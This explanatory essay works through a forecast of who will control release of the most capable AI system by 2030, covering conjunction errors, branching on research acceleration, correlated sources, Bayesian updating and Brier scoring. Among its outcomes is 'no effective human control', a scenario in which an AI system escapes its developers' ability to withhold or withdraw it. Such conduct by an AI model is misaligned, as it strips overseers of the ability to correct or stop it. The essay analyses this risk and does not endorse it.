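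A reader who found each step convincing might have guessed a much higher figure. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested professional forecasters on a similar problem. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion made the story easier to believe because it gave a reason for the break in relations.

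Multiplying 80 percent by itself can also exaggerate how unlikely a scenario is. If automating research makes each of the later steps 95 percent likely, the scenario's probability is 0.8 × 0.95^4, or 65 percent. The forecaster has to estimate the probability of each step assuming the previous ones have happened, when officials and companies would know much more than they do today.

An outcome can also be much more likely than any single story that leads to it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that developers have a 12 percent chance of first coming under government direction through a negotiated consortium, an 8 percent chance of doing so during a war, and a 5 percent chance of doing so through the rescue of a bankrupt company. Only one route can come first, so the chances add up to 25 percent. A forecaster would therefore learn little about whether officials will be helping to run a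 leading developer by 2029 from showing that the exact events of *AI 2027* have less than a 1 percent chance. For that question, the forecaster can leave out the Chinese theft and the role of any particular company, and keep only the steps officials would need to gain control.

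## A worked forecast that starts from a present-day map

The example below forecasts who will decide whether to release the most capable AI system at the end of 2030. It gives a probability to each of five outcomes, defined so that exactly one must turn out true. A system belongs to the leading class if it is at most three months behind the most capable one on an agreed index.

| Outcome | What would count on 31 December 2030 |
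|---|---|
| Several companies | At least two unrelated companies have systems in the leading class, and each decides on its own releases |
| One company | Only one company has such a system |
| Government-led project | A government decided when training of the most capable system started and stopped, and acquired the finished model |
| Wide diffusion | Anyone can download a system in the leading class |
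| No effective human control | Nobody can withhold or withdraw the most capable system, whatever their formal authority |

More than one description could fit, for example if a government project published its model. To keep the outcomes exclusive, the forecaster reads the table from the bottom up and uses the first description that applies.

By these rules, several companies are in control today. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. But this classification depends on the three-month window. Open-weight models are only about four months behind, so with a six-month window the present would count as wide diffusion.

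Unreleased systems have to count too, because keeping a model internal is also a decision about its release. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models behind Anthropic's recent research gains are internal.

### From persistence to two branches

The persistence forecast puts 100 percent on several companies. The same three developers have led since 2023, but three years of stability cannot justify certainty about the next four. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of a fourth stable year at 4/5, of a fifth after that at 5/6, and so on:

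4/5 × 5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8 = 50 percent

Counting in months gives 44 percent. These figures are a useful check on the forecast, but the rule doesn't account for why control might shift or who would gain it.

Much of the answer could depend on how soon AI takes over AI research, so the example splits there. In the fast branch, a leading developer's models improve at least three times as fast as they did before October 2025, mainly because of AI, at some point before the end of 2028. Everything else is the slow branch. The mixture weights each branch's estimates by the chance of that branch. If the fast branch has a 40 percent chance, a government-led project gets

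0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 15 = 21 percent

Every percentage in the next table is illustrative. The last column gives the kind of evidence that would set it.

| Outcome | Fast | Slow | Mixture | Evidence that would set the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several companies | 35 | 55 | 47 | How long leading groups have lasted; gaps between their models |
| One company | 20 | 5 | 11 | What a lead of a few months is worth; who owns the compute |
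| Government-led project | 30 | 15 | 21 | Historical base rates; expert forecasts; official actions |
| Wide diffusion | 5 | 24 | 16.4 | The open-weight lag; developers' publication policies |
| No effective human control | 10 | 1 | 4.6 | Tests of whether developers can stop their own systems |

A fast acceleration makes a short lead more valuable, which helps a single company and hurts open-weight developers. It also gives officials a stronger reason to take over and leaves everyone less time to notice a system escaping control. Control by several companies remains the most likely outcome in both branches, but with less than half the probability.

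### Evidence for the 40 percent

The best evidence on the split is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is hard to check because the 11-week investigation behind it drew on confidential data. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The threefold threshold for the fast branch is just above that interval. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI and found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the coming year. However, it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

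Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from these results. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power. She reasons that if the overall pace of progress doubled without faster growth in computing, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter equally to better algorithms, labour would have to be four to nine times as productive. She raises this to about ten because ideas get harder to find. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold gain, which is consistent with her estimate but is again a self-assessment.

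If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives that about a one-third chance on the current trajectory. On this evidence, 40 percent looks too low for the fast branch.

Other evidence points the other way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, only nine months before the branch's deadline. It also says that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. In November, OpenAI described its agents' performance as still uneven. Developers may also slow down deliberately. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's measures include delaying the main training of its next model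 by at least six weeks and keeping each new model out of capability research for 14 days. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models.

### Changing two of the numbers

A forecaster can find out which estimates matter by changing them. The table shows the effect of raising the chance of the fast branch from 40 to 70 percent, and then of raising that branch's figure for a government-led project from 30 to 50 percent while lowering its figure for several companies by the same 20 points.

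| Version | Several companies | One company | Government-led | Wide diffusion | No human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47 | 11 | 21 | 16.4 | 4.6 |
| Fast branch at 70% | 41 | 15.5 | 25.5 | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| Government-led at 50% in the fast branch | 39 | 11 | 29 | 16.4 | 4.6 |
| Both changes | 27 | 15.5 | 39.5 | 10.7 | 7.3 |

Control by several companies remains the most likely outcome after either change alone, but the two changes together put a government-led project well ahead. A forecaster who tested only one number at a time would overestimate how robust the ranking is.

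### Choosing what to branch on

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), by Tegan McCaslin, Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, the Forecasting Research Institute tested a way to find useful branching events. The researchers asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters which earlier events would change their answer to whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They accepted only events that the person considered at least 10 percent likely. Because a tree can have several levels, the 10 percent could be conditional on an earlier event.

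The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with clear rules for resolution. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what they would believe about extinction if the event did or did not happen. The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which depends on how much a forecaster expects to change their mind after learning the answer. A question therefore has little value if the event would change their mind a lot but almost certainly won't happen.

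Interview questions resolving by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the comparison questions, which were the AI questions with the most forecasters on two public platforms. But the sample was very small, and the forecasters answered difficult questions quickly. The method also took more than 20 interviews, so it suits only important subjects.

For the 2030 forecast, a simple version of the measure is the average change in one outcome's probability. Learning which branch is true would move a government-led project up 9 points or down 6, for an average of

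0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.2 points

Suppose that a major war has a 5 percent chance of happening and would raise the probability of a government-led project to 40 percent, while peace would leave it at 20 percent. Learning whether the war will happen would change the forecast by only 1.9 points on average. The speed of AI research is a better question to branch the forecast on, even though a war would have a larger effect if it happened.

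A branch records what accompanies an event, which may differ from what the event causes. Experts in the study thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems seriously disrupted people's rights by 2030, for instance by keeping 5 percent of voters out of a national election. One reader found this surprising, because such a warning might also lead governments to reduce the danger. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that those experts might not expect this kind of warning to provoke a useful response.

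The same caution applies to a law that limits automated research. Lawmakers might pass it because the research is already accelerating, and the law might slow the research. A forecaster who hears of the law could therefore raise the chance of the fast branch, even if the law's supporters are right that it makes that branch less likely than it would be without the law.

### Sources that share assumptions

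According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's report moved many people towards shorter timelines. Suppose the fast branch starts with a 40 percent chance, or odds of 2 to 3, and three commentators then argue for it. Each argument alone would double the odds. If the arguments rest on separate evidence, the odds become 16 to 3, or 84 percent. If all three rest on METR's report and add nothing to it, the odds double only once, to 4 to 3, or 57 percent.

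Cotra's argument adds some reasoning about labour and algorithms, so it deserves slightly more weight than a repetition would. But she had not seen the unredacted report, so she can't confirm its hidden evidence.

Averages have the same problem. If n equally good forecasts have errors with a correlation of r, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Five forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2. Nobody knows the true correlation for forecasts of control over AI, but a forecaster can list what each source relies on and group the ones that share it. The workshop on government-led projects belongs with the historical base rates, because its participants saw those data.

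Sources can also overlap because the same person wrote them. Adam Conner wrote the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and *The Many Open Questions* (2026), and both describe a new licensing regime for frontier models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a different political position, so it supports Conner's view better than a second piece by him does. However, it relies on the same two events, the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and the limited release of GPT-5.6.

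### When a company and a government both decide

The GPT-5.6 case doesn't fit neatly into any of the five outcomes. OpenAI trained the model and had planned an open launch. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, reports that the administration wanted to approve access customer by customer. The administration cleared the broad launch about two weeks later, according to the Center for American Progress.

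The government had much less formal authority than its part in these events suggests. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the June executive order disclaims any mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system that had no basis in statute. But a company that fears an export-control order may never challenge one in court.

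It is clearer to keep the five outcomes and ask separately whether a government could have blocked the release, as shown by an order the developer obeyed or an approval it waited for. Scoring GPT-5.6 as half company and half government would confuse certainty that two parties share a decision with a 50 percent chance that each one makes it alone.

GPT-5.6 then counts under several companies, with a government veto. Suppose that in 2030 governments hold such a veto in 40 percent of the cases where several companies lead and 60 percent of those where one does. Adding these to the cases of a government-led project gives

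21 + 0.4 × 47 + 0.6 × 11 = 46.4 percent

The chance that a government can stop the release is then more than twice the chance that it runs the project. Someone designing a law on releases may need the larger number, while someone worried about a military monopoly may need the smaller one.

### Scoring the forecast

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score for weather forecasts that works for any number of exclusive outcomes. For a single forecast it is

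score = Σ (f − E)²

where f is the probability given to an outcome and E is 1 if that outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete confidence in a wrong outcome scores 2. The simpler penalty for yes-or-no questions squares only the error on "yes", so it comes to half of Brier's score.

If a government-led project results, the mixture scores

0.47² + 0.11² + 0.79² + 0.164² + 0.046² = 0.89

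| Outcome in 2030 | Mixture | Certain persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Several companies | 0.37 | 0 |
| One company | 1.09 | 2 |
| Government-led project | 0.89 | 2 |
| Wide diffusion | 0.98 | 2 |
| No effective human control | 1.21 | 2 |

Persistence scores better than the mixture if nothing changes and much worse if anything does. If the mixture is right about the relative chances of the other four outcomes, persistence has the better expected score only when the chance that several companies remain in control is above about 74 percent.

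Brier wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to misstate their beliefs. He wrote that a forecaster who tries to beat the system with unjustified certainty "is fooling nobody but himself". Here, someone who believes the mixture expects a score of 0.69 from reporting it and a worse score, 1.06, from claiming certainty about several companies.

If the illustrative numbers are right, knowing in advance whether AI research will accelerate would improve the expected score only from 0.69 to 0.66. Most of the uncertainty lies within each branch, so the forecaster should look for a second branching event before refining the 40 percent estimate.

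The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* calculates a forecast's skill by dividing its score by a reference forecast's score and subtracting the result from 1. Skill is positive when the forecast did better than the reference. A forecast that is certain nothing will change is an awkward reference, because it scores 0 if nothing changes, and the calculation would then divide by 0. A reference that puts 80 percent on several companies and 5 percent on each alternative avoids this problem. Against that reference, the mixture's skill would be 0.43 if a government-led project resulted and −6.3 if several companies remained.

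One result in 2030 will be poor evidence of anyone's skill, since a good forecast can score badly once. Brier's example scored ten forecasts of rain, and their average score was 0.19, where lower scores are better. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so forecasting 30 percent every time would have scored 0.42. Someone forecasting who will control advanced AI needs many questions with earlier deadlines, such as whether a particular company will still be in the leading class next year.

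### Events that should change the forecast

Choosing these events in advance makes it harder to explain away unwelcome news. The forecaster should also decide which number each event will change.

| Event | When | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic extends the delay to its next model's training | January 2027 | Lower the chance of the fast branch slightly |
| California acts on proposals to cap self-improving AI and allow emergency shutdowns | From January 2027 | Raise the chance of a government veto |
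| A developer misses a White House accord deadline and the government penalises it | From 31 December 2026 | Raise the chance of a veto |
| OpenAI meets or misses its target for an automated researcher | March 2028 | Change the chance of the fast branch |
| An open-weight model comes within three months of the leader and stays there | Any time | Raise wide diffusion in both branches |
| Officials gain the power to start or stop a leading developer's training and acquire the model | Any time | Raise a government-led project in both branches |

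California could move faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that the state's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature, starting in January, on the proposals.

Bayes' rule gives the size of a change. Suppose OpenAI has an 80 percent chance of meeting its target in the fast branch and 30 percent in the slow one. If it succeeds, the chance of the fast branch becomes

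(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 64 percent

If it fails, the chance falls to 16 percent. Success and failure are equally likely on these numbers, so the expected estimate is the average of 64 and 16, which is the original 40 percent. A forecaster who would raise the estimate after either result should have raised it already.

OpenAI also decides whether it has met its own target, so an independent measurement should change the forecast more than a company announcement does.

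### Missing outcomes, disputed results and absent data

No calculation can reveal an outcome that the forecaster left out. The five outcomes have no obvious place for an international consortium that runs the only leading project, and they don't cover a court case in which a company and a government both claim the right to release a model. If something outside the list happened, the mixture would score 1.31. An "other" category wouldn't identify who had control, but giving it 5 percent and shrinking the rest in proportion would lower that score to 1.18. If several companies remained, the change would raise the score by only 0.02.

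Some outcomes may also be impossible to verify. Conner notes that the administration has not published its framework for reviewing frontier models, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether a release needed approval. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this makes the findings harder to check but said that publishing the evidence could help others go faster. Even if he is right, the company controls evidence needed to decide which branch of the forecast came true. A panel could rule on disputed cases, but it would need access to that evidence.

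Several of the probabilities have almost no data behind them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers, warns that its respondents often disagreed so much that few could be close to the truth. Averaging their answers doesn't resolve the disagreement. The figure for no effective human control is the least reliable, because no comparable case exists. If the fast branch's 10 percent could be anywhere from 1 to 30 percent, the mixture's 4.6 percent could be anywhere from 1 to 12.6 percent.

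Brier scores would do little to correct that estimate. If people keep control, forecasting a 5 percent chance of losing it instead of 1 percent adds only 0.0024 to that outcome's part of the score, although the difference could matter greatly to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention. *The Probability Conflation* (2023) goes further and doubts that better probability estimates bring decision-makers real benefits. That seems too sweeping for control over AI, since a law that works only if private developers are in control looks much riskier at 21 percent than at zero. But the evidence isn't precise enough to support a choice that depends on whether the figure is 21 or 25 percent.
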